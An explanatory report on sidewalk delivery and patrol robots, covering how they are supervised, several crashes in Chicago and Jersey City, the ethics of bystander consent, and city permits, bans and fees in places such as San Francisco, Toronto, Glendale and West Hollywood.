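# Delivery and patrol robots in public spaces: rules, incidents and the people who never agreed to them

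## What sidewalk robots are and how they are supervised

Delivery robots are small wheeled machines that carry food or parcels along sidewalks (pavements, in Britain). They mostly drive themselves, while people monitor them remotely and steer or stop them when needed. Patrol robots carry cameras and other sensors through car parks, malls, stations and streets for a security firm, a property owner or a police force. Both kinds move among bystanders, people who encounter a robot without having chosen to use it. Bystanders have not accepted any terms, as a customer does in an app, and it is unclear what consent could mean on a public path.

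The robot delivery business is about a decade old. Two of the people behind Skype founded Starship Technologies in 2014. The company ran trials in Britain in 2016 and opened a commercial service in Milton Keynes, north of London, in 2018. Serve Robotics began in 2017 as a project inside the delivery firm Postmates and became a separate company in 2021, after Uber bought Postmates. Demand for contactless delivery during the pandemic helped fleet operators, especially on American university campuses. Amazon tested a robot called Scout in several US cities but later gave it up.

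Fleets are now large enough for residents of some cities to meet robots daily. Starship runs more than 3,000 at some 300 locations in eight countries, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026). Serve has deployed more than 2,000, but well under half that number were out on sidewalks on an average day in the second quarter of 2026. Serve Robotics (2026) reported that an average of 792 robots made deliveries on a given day that quarter, up from 160 a year earlier, and the newer figure includes indoor hospital robots.

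Coco Robotics, a Californian company, and Serve together had about 100 robots in Chicago in the spring of 2026, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article reposted by GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. Browning (2026), in *Deliveroo signs exclusive UK robot deal with Coco Robotics*, reported that Coco planned to start in London's Canary Wharf in October, then expand to five more UK towns and cities. Avride, a Texan company that also develops self-driving cars, was active in 30 US markets by November 2026 and had made more than a million deliveries.

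Most delivery robots are about the size of a large picnic cooler. *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*, the British Science Museum Group's catalogue entry for a 2017 machine, lists its weight as 25 kilograms, its width as 57 centimetres and its length as 70. The body is only 57 centimetres high, so a flag on a pole raises the total height to 119. The robot carries up to 9 kilograms of goods at about 6 kilometres per hour, an average walking speed, and can lift its rear wheels to climb a kerb. Avride's robots in Jersey City are similar, weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and travelling at up to 5 miles per hour, according to NJDOT BPRC, a bicycle and pedestrian resource centre linked to New Jersey's transport department.

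Serve's newest model can reach 11 miles per hour (18 kilometres per hour), according to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025 that the company filed with US securities regulators, though it may travel more slowly among pedestrians. Its top speed is three times the speed of the older Starship robot, which at equal weight would give it nine times the energy in a collision.

Patrol robots tend to be much heavier than delivery robots. The best-known American model, the K5 from the Californian company Knightscope, is a rounded upright machine about five feet tall that weighs around 400 pounds (180 kilograms) and moves at walking pace. Customers pay for what a patrol robot's cameras record, while a delivery robot uses its cameras mainly for driving. This difference is shrinking, since Serve has begun to license video and laser-scan data from its delivery robots to other firms.

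### One delivery, step by step

A Serve robot starts the day at a depot near its operating area. When an order arrives from a platform such as Uber Eats or DoorDash, the robot drives to the restaurant and waits outside until staff load the food. Its software then has to solve several problems at once, and each can fail in a different way.

A sidewalk robot must know where it is. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres between tall buildings, enough to confuse a sidewalk with a traffic lane, so operators combine it with other sensors and maps. Starship's robots work in neighbourhoods the company has already mapped. But a map goes out of date whenever a builder puts up scaffolding or a utility crew closes half the path.

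The robot must also detect people and objects. Cameras capture images. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections, and ultrasonic sensors do the same with sound. Software trained on earlier footage then labels what the sensors pick up (a pedestrian, a doorway, a traffic signal) and estimates where each moving thing will go next.

Designers rely on overlap between sensors, so that one catches what another misses. Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 exposed the limits of this approach. On March 22 a Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. Ali Kashani, the company's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed at the same moment, which he called unusual. But clean glass is difficult for both cameras and lasers to detect, and a shared cause like this can make several sensors fail together. If the failures were independent, three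 sensors that each miss one object in a thousand would all miss the same one only once in a billion. In the news article that GRASP Lab reposted, Vijay Kumar, Penn's dean of engineering, pointed out that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can wash the dirt off. A doctoral student in his laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor, because sound bounces off glass. Serve already lists ultrasonics among its robots' sensors, so having one evidently doesn't guarantee that a robot will avoid glass. The company's immediate fix was a cruder but probably sensible one, which was to make its robots slow down near bus shelters.

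The software then looks for a route around the people it has detected, and Serve's robots are supposed to slow or stop when a pedestrian approaches from any direction. Stopping is the standard safe response. It is usually safe for the robot, but whether it is safe for other people depends on where the robot stops. NJDOT BPRC photographed a robot in Jersey City that had halted at a crosswalk because an illegally parked car blocked the curb ramp, the slope that lets wheels pass between sidewalk and roadway. A robot stopped in such a spot becomes a second obstacle for anyone who needs the ramp.

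An error can do the most harm when a robot is crossing a road. Serve programs its robots to cross only at controlled intersections and only on a "walk" signal, and a remote supervisor can assist. Starship reports more than 125,000 road crossings a day across its fleet, so a mistake made once in a million crossings would happen about every eight days. The software can also misread the signal. After one of its robots entered a Tallinn crossing on red in October 2026, Starship blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an incident database.

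When the software finds no acceptable way forward, a remote supervisor can usually get the robot moving again by steering it or choosing another route. If the battery is flat or a wheel is broken, someone has to go to the robot, which stays where it stopped until they arrive.

The delivery ends with a handover at the curb, where the customer comes outside and unlocks the robot's lid with an app or a code on its screen. A courier would climb the stairs, but the robot takes up sidewalk space until the customer comes down.

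### What a remote supervisor can do

Serve's supervisors watch live video sent over mobile networks, so they see only what the robots' cameras cover, with a slight delay. At top speed a robot travels five metres per second, so with a half-second delay it is two and a half metres ahead of where the video shows it. Citing the potential for human error, Serve does not rely only on people for emergency stops. The onboard system is designed to override a supervisor's command and brake if the supervisor steers the robot towards a collision.

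That protection is limited by what the sensors can detect. In the second Chicago crash, two days after Serve's, a Coco robot hit another glass bus shelter. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that muted light had made the glass difficult to detect and that a remote operator had decided to go around a post by driving through the shelter, according to the article on the GRASP Lab website. Neither the operator nor the robot had detected the glass. Coco responded with more training and banned its robots from passing through bus shelters, regardless of what the operator can see.

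Operators are vague about how many robots each person supervises, the number a city would most want to know. Serve Robotics says a single supervisor can oversee "multiple deliveries simultaneously", and presents this as a cost advantage over competitors whose robots need constant remote driving. Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, about half of them in operations, but these figures are not enough to work out the ratio because the company also buys remote piloting from outside firms, some with service centres abroad.

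The ratio of robots to supervisors matters because calls for help do not arrive evenly. Rain, a street festival or a failed traffic light can stop many robots within minutes, and a supervisor who easily handles ten on a quiet afternoon may then have several waiting in crosswalks. Companies still face strong commercial pressure to raise the ratio. If a person had to watch each of Starship's daily crossings for 30 seconds, that alone would take more than 1,000 hours of work a day, or about 130 eight-hour shifts.

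The connection can also fail. Serve's robots have a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, electronics or computing fails. The company does not list loss of the mobile connection as a trigger for the brake, although it says connectivity problems could lead to an injury. It also warns that congestion, slow connections or power cuts could disrupt its outside piloting centres. A robot that loses its connection can either carry on alone or stop and wait. Carrying on is reasonable if the software is as capable as its maker believes. Stopping is fine on a wide sidewalk but dangerous when the robot is halfway across a road.

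A large outage would put a whole fleet in this position at once. NJDOT BPRC reports that more than 1,500 of Waymo's self-driving taxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and needed human assistance, which slowed the emergency services. A stalled delivery robot takes up far less space than a car, but it blocks the sidewalk, where people in wheelchairs have the fewest ways around it.

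### Claims of autonomy and the evidence for them

Starship describes its crossings as fully autonomous "at Level 4 without active human supervision". On the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote for road vehicles, a Level 4 system does all the driving within a defined set of conditions. If something fails, it brings itself to a safe state without relying on a person to take over. Serve Robotics also claims Level 4, but its wording is looser. It says its robots can operate without a human in the loop "for periods of time" in their intended environments, which could mean only the stretch between two intersections. Starship's wording may also allow for some supervision, since a person who waits for a robot to call is arguably not supervising actively.

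Both claims could be true, but they are compatible with very different amounts of human work, and the published numbers do not narrow the range much. Serve Robotics, for instance, advertises a 99.8% delivery completion rate. This is the share of orders that arrived, and it would include any for which a supervisor steered the robot across every road on its route. A useful measure of autonomy would be how often, and for how long, a person takes control per kilometre driven, broken down by crossings, crowds and weather. Operators could log this, and a city could require them to.

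As far as is documented, the robots drive themselves along ordinary stretches of sidewalk, and people help at some crossings and when a robot gets stuck. At least one of the Chicago crashes followed directly from a human routing decision. Serve argues that robots which depend mainly on human oversight cannot be the safest, because people make errors. The Coco crash fits that argument, but Serve's own crash two days earlier shows that sensor errors can still cause crashes without human involvement.

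Avride says its robots need no continuous oversight. In October 2025, one of them collided with a cyclist in a Jersey City bike lane, and the cyclist suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. According to NJDOT BPRC, the robot appeared to leave the scene immediately, until a bystander stopped it. If nobody is watching a robot, its software has to detect that a collision has happened and that someone may be hurt, which is a different task from avoiding obstacles. If the software can't do this, people nearby are left with the responsibility to respond.

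### Whose sidewalk it is

In the United States, a sidewalk is usually part of the public right-of-way, the strip of land that also holds the road. The adjacent building's owner may own the ground underneath, and many cities make that owner repair the paving or clear the snow, but the public has the right to pass. The city decides what else may stand or move there, using powers that the state grants and can take back. Plazas, campuses and mall car parks are often private land, even where they feel public. Their owners can admit a robot without asking the city for permission to use the space, and patrol robots do much of their work on such land.

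Sidewalk robots do not fit easily into traffic law, which was written for vehicles with drivers and for pedestrians. Vehicle rules depend on a driver who can be licensed and fined, and they generally keep motor vehicles off the sidewalk except to cross it. Pedestr ​ian rules give people the right of way to protect them from injury. A delivery robot has no one aboard, and the closest thing to its driver may be a contractor in another country who supervises several robots and was watching a different one when something went wrong.

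Serve Robotics says that delivery robots are generally allowed by default on most American sidewalks. That may well be true in practice, but such a default often means only that legislators had not considered the robots. More than 25 states have since passed laws that expressly permit them, most often as "personal delivery devices". The conditions vary by state, and NJDOT BPRC finds no uniform policy on how the robots may use sidewalks. Pennsylvania instead put them in an existing legal category, so a delivery robot on a Philadelphia sidewalk is legally a pedestrian.

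## What consent can mean in a public place

Until a few years ago, robotics researchers had no agreed word for bystanders. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and three colleagues proposed "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, in *The Forgotten in HRI* (2020), their call for papers for a workshop on human-robot interaction (HRI). The term describes people who merely happen to be where a robot is, as distinct from users, whom designers usually have in mind. Delivery robots were the workshop's main example.

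Other researchers took up the idea. *Incidental Encounters with Robots* (2022), a field study, applied the term to more than 300 outdoor encounters. Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024), in *What we learn on the streets*, drew the theme "People not Users" from interviews with a delivery robot company. The organisers of *SIERA24*, a 2024 workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, still judged robots poorly equipped to deal with bystanders. Much of this research is about how robots should behave towards bystanders. Whether robots may be there without bystanders' agreement is a separate question, which depends on what counts as agreement.

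### Three senses of consent

Individual informed consent is the most demanding kind of consent. It comes from medical research, where the Nuremberg Code of 1947 made the subject's voluntary consent essential. The person must be able to decide, be free to refuse and understand what is involved. *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) applies this standard to companies that test risky machines in public. At a minimum, a company would have to tell people that they are subjects of an experiment, describe its purpose, explain the foreseeable risks and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.

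A city council or legislature can instead authorise robots on everyone's behalf. Its decision binds people who voted the other way and people who have never heard of it, though a later vote can reverse it. But tourists, children and commuters from the next town have no vote in the city. On private land, the owner may be able to allow robots without any vote.

People may also have a real chance to avoid the robot, but only if they notice it in time and can go elsewhere without much trouble. This chance is not strictly consent, because someone who walks past a robot may have accepted it or may not have seen it. It does preserve some of the control over their movements that consent is meant to protect.

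An ordinary encounter offers little of any of these. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed commercial delivery robots on foot for a week at each of two sites in Seoul. About 650,000 people a day pass through the busier site. The robots there were roughly knee-high, and pedestrians looking straight ahead often dodged them at the last moment. At both sites, people consistently had to give way to the robots, which rarely yielded. The robots sounded a car horn or played a polite recording asking people to let them pass.

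A commuter there had given no individual consent. Authorisation came indirectly, from a national ministry that had exempted the robots from road traffic rules for two years and from municipal governments that supported the projects. The commuter could avoid the robots, but had to do nearly all the avoiding. Cheon and Shin's paper is mainly about a research method and presents its findings as partial, so it is unclear how common this pattern is elsewhere.

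Robots can need even less authorisation in the United States. In *Robots in Space*, Marks (2019) compared sidewalk robots with drones, self-driving cars and larger delivery pods, and found that sidewalk robots faced the fewest legal hurdles. State laws passed since then can also stop cities from deciding whether to allow the robots on their sidewalks. Officials can survey residents, as they did in one Chicago ward, but the results are not binding.

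People may not be consenting simply by walking down a street where they know robots operate. In *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on testing technology outside the laboratory, Mollen (2025) argues that such tests "couple" using the street with being a research subject, though the two could be separate. People can then avoid being subjects only by giving up the street. A sign on a lamp post tells them about the test but doesn't give them another way to avoid it. How much this matters depends on the place. Going around a plaza may take an extra minute, but a resident can hardly give up the sidewalk outside the front door.

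### The pilot programme as an experiment

A pilot programme is a permission, limited in time or place, that a city grants to learn something. The operator also learns from every crossing its robots attempt and every obstacle that stops them. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) proposed treating the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because nobody can reliably predict its effects on society. He would judge such experiments by four principles from research on human subjects: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people justly.

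In *Will Illinois lawmakers let Waymo "Move fast and break things" in Chicago?*, Steinke (2026) asked whether the city's residents were becoming "involuntary test subjects". Steinke, who used to work in clinical and psychological research, was writing about driverless cars, but the reasoning also applies to sidewalk robots. Unlike passengers, other road users do not choose to encounter a driverless taxi, and the company uses data from the streets they share to improve its product.

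Millar and Heppner point out that even in the worst months of the pandemic, nobody would have accepted releasing a vaccine to the public to test its safety. Besides consent, they would borrow two other rules from medicine. The first is the standard of care, under which a trial may not withhold the best established treatment from its subjects. They think Uber broke the equivalent rule in Arizona when it switched off a Volvo's factory emergency braking to test its own driving software. The test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. The second rule is adverse event reporting, which would require companies to disclose harms and could halt a test once the harms passed an agreed threshold.

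Their cases are cars and social media, and their argument covers only technologies that pose significant risks to people's wellbeing. It is debatable whether a 25-kilogram machine moving at walking pace poses such risks, but the cyclist's injuries in Jersey City are evidence that it sometimes might. On a sidewalk, the closest thing to a standard of care is probably keeping the path clear, and a stalled robot blocks it.

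### When ethics boards waive consent

Research on people does not always require their consent. US federal rules let an ethics board waive it if the study poses minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver and does not harm the subjects' rights. The board at Cornell Tech, a graduate campus in New York, waived consent for the study in *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025). For two weeks, researchers sent two remotely steered trash barrels on wheels around a city plaza with a 360-degree camera on board. They did not ask passers-by for consent beforehand. In another field study, *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers obtained verbal consent for interviews but did not seek it from people they recorded incidentally.

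A slow delivery robot could plausibly meet the same conditions, so a lack of individual consent is not enough to condemn a pilot. But the New York researchers needed a board's approval before they started. As Steinke notes, the research rules do not automatically govern commercial tests, so an operator may never have to show anyone that its risks are minimal or that it needs to test in public. The federal rules also measure "minimal" against the risks of daily life, so the threshold could rise as robots become part of it. A pilot can therefore reasonably borrow independent review from research, along with the duty to justify doing without consent.

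People can also be informed without being asked for permission. Passers-by in New York wanted to know who had deployed the robot barrels and why, whether the camera was recording and who could see the video. They had few technical questions. The researchers suggested signs that name the owner and symbols that show what happens to the footage. Most people who agreed to an interview liked the robots, while those who disliked them tended to leave or refuse. A study like this is therefore most likely to miss the people who would withhold consent.

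Mollen finds a deeper difficulty, which he calls the identification problem. Researchers cannot ask for consent if they cannot list the people a test will affect. Without that list, they also cannot offer people a way to withdraw, compensate them for harm, explain the study to them afterwards or check that the risks are shared fairly. A pedestrian who appears in a robot's video, for instance, has no participant number to quote when asking the company to delete it.

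Mollen concludes that tests outside the laboratory need their own research ethics, because many existing norms couldn't be applied without severely changing the tests. A city can supply some of the missing protection by ending the pilot, which amounts to withdrawing everyone at once, and by requiring insurance that pays people who couldn't have been identified in advance.

### Cars, cyclists and security cameras

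Pedestrians never individually agreed to cars, cyclists or the cameras above shop doors, and public life would stop if each of them could veto a risk. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would accept a particular robot and that 500 people meet it in a day. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. Requiring everyone's consent would keep buses and dogs off the street for the same reason.

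This reply rules out requiring everyone's individual consent. Steinke concedes that such consent is impractical and argues that this is why independent oversight and public input matter. Robots may still need more justification than bicycles, depending on how the two differ in who benefits, who bears the risk, how new the risk is and whether people can avoid it.

Most people can ride a bicycle or travel by car at some point, so many of those who bear the risk one day create it on another. But the direct benefits of delivery robots go to customers, restaurants and operators. Marks lists wider benefits that manufacturers claim, including less congestion, lower emissions and help for people with reduced mobility. The congestion claim has some basis. A study in Arlington, Virginia, reported by Scientific American, found that 73% of freight and delivery vehicles parked outside authorised areas,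 often blocking bike lanes and crosswalks. Robots would help only if they replaced those vehicles, but a small robot carrying one meal may instead replace a courier's bicycle or the customer's walk.

Operators also gain video and driving experience from the street. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that driverless car companies should share the data they collect about the public. A similar condition in a robot permit could give bystanders something in return, at least if the shared data did not identify them.

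The burdens are mostly small, but they fall on people who may gain nothing. In the Canadian law article *Robots, Regulation, and the Changing Nature of Public Space*, Thomasen (2020) draws on the anthropologists Sally Applin and Michael Fischer to argue that sidewalk robots depend on the cooperation and labour of passers-by. People make room for a robot, free it when it is stuck or open a door for it. Mollen describes two standards for weighing such burdens, both from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under the collective standard, a risk is acceptable if total benefits outweigh total risks, and a well-run fleet might pass. Under the individual standard, each person exposed must gain more than they risk. A pedestrian who never orders anything probably does not, unless emptier roads make up for the trouble. But that pedestrian gains just as little from a bicycle courier, so this objection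 is not specific to robots.

Thomasen bases her argument on the difference between people and machines. Her first principle is that a robot's entry into a public space should never take priority over people's access to it and use of it. Her second is that where robots make a space more accessible, lawmakers should be wary of rules that give this access to some people and deny it to others. She also rejects the idea that companies should be free to use public space and train robots in it because it is public. A courier is a member of the public as well as a worker, whereas a robot is only a company's equipment. Someone who sees a sidewalk mainly as a transport route may not share this view of what public space is for.

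Her first principle is also hard to turn into a working rule. A later paper, *On the Practicalities of Robots in Public Spaces*, tests ideal rules for delivery robots against the available technology and examines whether a robot with imperfect sensors would stop out of caution or break the law. A robot that must always yield has to recognise people reliably, and one that stops whenever it is unsure may block them.

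Cars are far more dangerous than delivery robots, but their risks are familiar, and drivers need licences and usually insurance. Robots have a much shorter record, and people have not settled how to behave around them. In Seoul, pedestrians touched them freely, and some opened the lids of parked ones. After the robots had been running there for more than a year, people were still the ones giving way, so familiarity alone may not correct that.

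The history of the car is not entirely reassuring either, because, as Thomasen notes, cars prompted laws that restricted once-common activities in public. She warns that cities could likewise ban loitering on sidewalks to keep robots moving. Security cameras are a weaker precedent because consent rules apply to some of their uses, such as when companies collect face scans in Illinois.

The comparison with cars is least convincing when it comes to how easily people can avoid them. Pedestrians can avoid most traffic by keeping to the sidewalk, but that is where delivery robots operate. An alert adult on a wide path can easily step around one, but in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024), people with mobility disabilities said they felt they had to compete with robots for space. Patrol robots can also be used to keep people away. Thomasen cites an animal charity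 in San Francisco that used one to discourage an encampment on public land beside its building. People who pack up their tents because of a robot have avoided it, but that hardly makes up for the fact that they never consented to it.

The harder a robot is to avoid, the stronger a city's reasons for authorising it should be. A clear notice and a robot that reliably yields may be enough on a wide promenade. Before allowing robots on a narrow sidewalk that residents cannot do without, a city should ask for safety evidence from elsewhere and set a date on which the permission lapses unless the council votes to renew it.

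## City permits, bans and fees, and state laws that overrule them

San Francisco's permits for delivery robots expire on a set date. The city's rules, among the strictest in the United States, began as a proposed ban. In 2017 Norman Yee, a member of the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, proposed with three colleagues to make every robot delivery trip on a public sidewalk a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail or both. That autumn the Board replaced the ban with a permit for testing. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017), which passed 10–0 that December, still shows the ban crossed out above the permit.

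### San Francisco's permit

San Francisco's rules for delivery robots took effect in January 2018 as Section 794 of its Public Works Code, *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks*. The section defines a delivery device as a motorised machine that carries goods on city sidewalks for commercial purposes, with nobody sitting or standing on it to control it. A robot that someone steers remotely therefore counts as autonomous. Patrol robots are not covered because they carry no goods. The section allows delivery devices only for research and development testing, so a company cannot run an ordinary delivery service under it.

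A San Francisco testing permit lasts 180 days. The public works director can extend it twice, by 90 days each time, if the company first hands over its test data and reports any safety incidents. Each company can test up to three robots at once, with a limit of nine citywide. SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing* reported an application fee of $860 for one robot and $1,995 for three.

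Companies can test only in districts zoned for "Production, Design and Repair", which are mostly industrial, and must avoid streets the city has identified as having many serious traffic injuries. The sidewalk needs an effective width of six feet (1.8 metres) or enough room for a disabled person to pass during the test. The robots may not exceed 3 miles per hour and must yield to pedestrians and cyclists and make a warning noise as they move. Each must carry an identifier and the company's contact details.

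A human operator must also stay within 30 feet (9 metres) of the robot for the whole test. This condition probably protects bystanders more than any other, since the operator can lift a stuck robot off a curb ramp. It also removes most of the commercial benefit of using a robot, because the company has to pay someone to walk along with every delivery.

The company needs general liability, automotive liability and workers' compensation insurance, although the section sets no minimum sums. It must also cover any claims against the city that arise from its tests. Breaking the rules can lead to criminal fines of $100 to $500, a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or an administrative penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. A well-funded company may worry more about losing its permit, because if the director revokes it for a breach of its conditions, the company can never get another.

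People who live or work along a test route have an unusual amount of say. The company must post notices there for 20 days, during which anyone can comment, and the director must hold a public hearing on each application. Anyone who disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Board of Supervisors for $300, which the clerk may waive for neighbourhood groups. The company may not operate its robots while the appeal is pending.

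### San Francisco since 2018

San Francisco gave its first approval in August 2019, allowing Postmates to test three robots for 180 days, according to Automotive Fleet's *San Francisco Grants Postmates Delivery Robot Permission to Test on Sidewalks* (2019). That December the Board of Supervisors created an Office of Emerging Technology to review new devices before they appeared on the streets. The Board's *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) lists the principles behind the office, including that people's safety and convenience come before any use of the technology and that companies, not the public, pay for their use of public infrastructure.

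San Francisco's limits on delivery robots have hardly changed. The application form, San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Device (ADD) on Sidewalks* (2025), still allows a maximum of three robots. In January 2026 Serve, the successor to the Postmates project, was still working with city officials and hoping to launch commercially, according to ABC7 News' *Your future delivery order in SF might be dropped off* (2026). A commercial service would need a new rule or an exception to Section 794.

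The ordinance has worked if its aim was to keep sidewalks clear, but it has been a poor way to learn about robots. The city would learn little from nine slow machines with attendants, confined to industrial districts, about how an unattended fleet would operate on a shopping street at dinner time. *San Francisco bans delivery robots*, a blog post from the time of the vote, predicted that companies from outside the city would do only limited early testing there because other places welcomed them. That is roughly what happened, although San Francisco can now study the results from those places without having taken the risk itself.

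### Toronto's ban

Toronto decided not to test sidewalk robots. Ontario had proposed a ten-year pilot that would let robots use sidewalks at up to 10 kilometres per hour if they had brakes, lights, audible signals and insurance and yielded to pedestrians. Toronto's Accessibility Advisory Committee proposed a ban in response. Wessling (2021), in *Toronto considers banning sidewalk robots*, reported the committee's concern that robots would be hazards for older people, children and people with low mobility or vision. Councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam, who recommended the ban, called the pilot "yet another dangerous hazard in the public realm" for the same groups.

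The proposed ban covered sidewalks and bike paths, with a $150 fine. It applied to any machine that did not run on muscle power, was automated or remotely controlled, and carried no passengers. The last condition exempted powered wheelchairs. The ban would have applied to Tiny Mile, a local company whose small pink robots, controlled by people miles away, had been making deliveries since September 2020. Tiny Mile took them off the streets before the council voted.

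The council passed the ban in December 2021. Gavin MacGregor and Mischa Young, writing in Policy Options some years later, mention no repeal. They say the accessibility committee had cited the Ontarians with Disabilities Act, a provincial law, and that Ottawa restricted the robots soon afterwards on similar grounds. Tiny Mile had planned to have 200 robots out by 2023 but never did.

The ban gave the committee what it had asked for, and it is much easier to enforce than a permit because an officer who sees a robot knows that somebody has broken the rule. But it rested on little local evidence. MacGregor and Young describe only a few incidents in Canada, where fleets were small, and they want large observational studies before cities allow wider use. Toronto cannot host such a study of working delivery fleets while its ban stands. Waiting for evidence from elsewhere is reasonable for a city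 that sees little benefit in the robots, but the results may not apply to Toronto's sidewalks in winter.

### Glendale's moratorium that never took effect

Serve began delivering in Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, in January 2025. Glendale had no rule allowing or prohibiting the robots. Councilmember Dan Brotman told LAist in *Delivery bots* that the company had never contacted the council. Serve says it works with cities before it launches but acknowledged that Glendale's leaders had been caught off guard, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*.

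On March 31, 2026, Glendale's council voted 3–2 to have staff draft a moratorium for a later decision, along with an alternative proposal for rules and fees. Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City* described this as a vote to "bring back" a moratorium. Some news reports took it to be an immediate halt, including Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*, which reported that the council had approved a moratorium. Serve announced that it was moving robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles. The following month, ABC7's *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands* confirmed that the council had not yet passed the moratorium.

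The council had little information about the robots when it debated them in March. Councilmember Vartan Gharpetian asked how many there were and where they had come from. One member had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. Ara Najarian, then the mayor, replied that the robots stopped for pedestrians and were not knocking down disabled people. He added that human couriers double-parked and blocked traffic.

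In July the council declined to adopt the moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot instead. Butcher reports in *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* that staff had recommended a one-year pilot in a defined area, with 25 robots for each of the two operators. Several members wanted changes, including speed limits and a wider area, so the detailed rules have to come back to the council. Ardy Kassakhian, by then mayor, voted against the pilot. He conceded that the robots had some use but disliked "discouraging people to get out of their homes or offices" to fetch a meal.

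The threat of a moratorium did produce information. Serve told the council that it had made 20,000 deliveries for 182 local businesses, or about 36 a day. Its representative counted each delivery as a car trip avoided, which probably overstates the number. Staff surveyed 38 businesses, and the 13 restaurants that used the robots rated them 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Several shops that did not use them worried about crowded sidewalks and pedestrian safety. Brotman had asked in the spring whether the robots made sidewalks harder for people in wheelchairs to use. A survey of wheelchair users on Brand Boulevard, one of the main streets, would have helped more to answer that question.

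### West Hollywood's fees

West Hollywood has had robots since 2020, when it licensed Postmates to run three of them for three months, in daytime and with a human chaperone. It added rules in 2021, including a ban on using substandard sidewalks, according to WEHOonline (2024). The 2020 licence gave the city little leverage if an operator misbehaved. Minutes from the City of West Hollywood record that a resident, Mikie Friedman, asked it to end the pilot because of safety risks and barriers for disabled people. A robot and a mobility scooter have since collided there.

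The council moved to a permanent programme instead. The City of West Hollywood (2025) scheduled the final vote on a new chapter of its municipal code for December 15, 2025, and the programme began on January 1, 2026. Tu, in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, reports that Serve and Coco now pay annual fees, as well as penalties if their robots breach disability access rules or leave the permitted area. They also pay a flat $4 per robot per day as a share of advertising revenue. All of this money goes into a fund for accessibility improvements.

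City staff estimated that the programme could raise $40,000 to $80,000 a year. At $4 a day, one robot brings in $1,460 a year, so advertising alone would reach that range with about 27 to 55 robots. A curb ramp usually costs thousands of dollars, so the fund might pay for a handful each year, which would help the people who need those ramps but would not be enough to repair a city's sidewalks.

The flat rate is easy to check because the city only has to count robots, not audit advertising contracts. But an operator pays the same for a robot with a lucrative film advertisement as for one with a cheap sticker. Los Angeles, which charges flat permit fees, is considering a charge for each trip. That would track sidewalk use more closely, though the city would have to trust or verify the operators' trip counts. Charging for robots also gives a city a financial interest in having more of them.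 West Hollywood limits this problem somewhat by reserving the money for access, but the fund still grows with the number of robots.

Fees can be high enough to act as a ban. In Philadelphia, Councilmember Jeffery Young has proposed a $1,000 surcharge on every robot delivery that uses the sidewalks. No operator could absorb that, since the average human delivery costs about $10, according to Serve's chief executive. In *Ten years after Philly killed hitchBOT, the robots are back*, Ouellette (2026) argues that Philadelphia should copy West Hollywood instead. She is a social psychologist who studies aggression towards robots, and she felt unsettled herself when she first encountered one of the new machines.

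### Robot data for sidewalk repair

Operators would often rather give cities data than money. A delivery robot records the surface it drives over, so it can log cracked paving, missing ramps and badly parked scooters. Boston has invited companies to run a trial, starting with at most 12 robots, and asks them to be open to collecting such data. The city's conditions, listed in its *Sidewalk delivery robots*, also include a speed of about 5 miles per hour and a weight limit of 150 pounds with cargo.

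Robot.com, formerly called Kiwibot, recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalk problems in Washington, D.C. and neighbouring Arlington in 2025 and graded each problem by severity. The company says Washington requires it to provide this information. Tu found that cities do not appear to be using such data to improve access, with one exception. On Abbot Kinney Boulevard in Venice, Los Angeles, missing curb ramps had cut off some blocks for wheelchair users and Coco's robots. Coco used its routing software to identify three ramps that would make the whole area reachable, and the city added them.

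The software was valuable there because it ranked ramps by how much of the network each would connect. The rest of the process was ordinary. Coco contacted the council district's office, which coordinated with city departments. Operators still have no way to pay for a ramp directly. Cities seem to lack repair money more than lists of defects. Streetsblog California (2022) reported that a researcher named Larco raised the same doubt after an earlier four-city pilot, in which Kiwibot's robots had mapped poor walking conditions.

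Data from delivery robots can also mislead a city about where sidewalks need repair, because robots go where restaurants and paying customers are, and operators keep them off the worst sidewalks. A neighbourhood with broken paving and few delivery orders would produce little data, so the city might conclude that nothing there needed fixing.

Some cities have therefore sent out robots built to survey sidewalks. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that Hoboken, New Jersey, planned to use robots called Daxbots to record sidewalks and curb cuts in July and August 2026. Pleasanton, California, used one too. In *Robot traverses sidewalks, streets in Pleasanton to assess accessibility, safety*, Trujano (2026) reports seeing it cross Main Street against a red light. A survey robot can cover every street on a list, and the city can stop using it when the survey is done.

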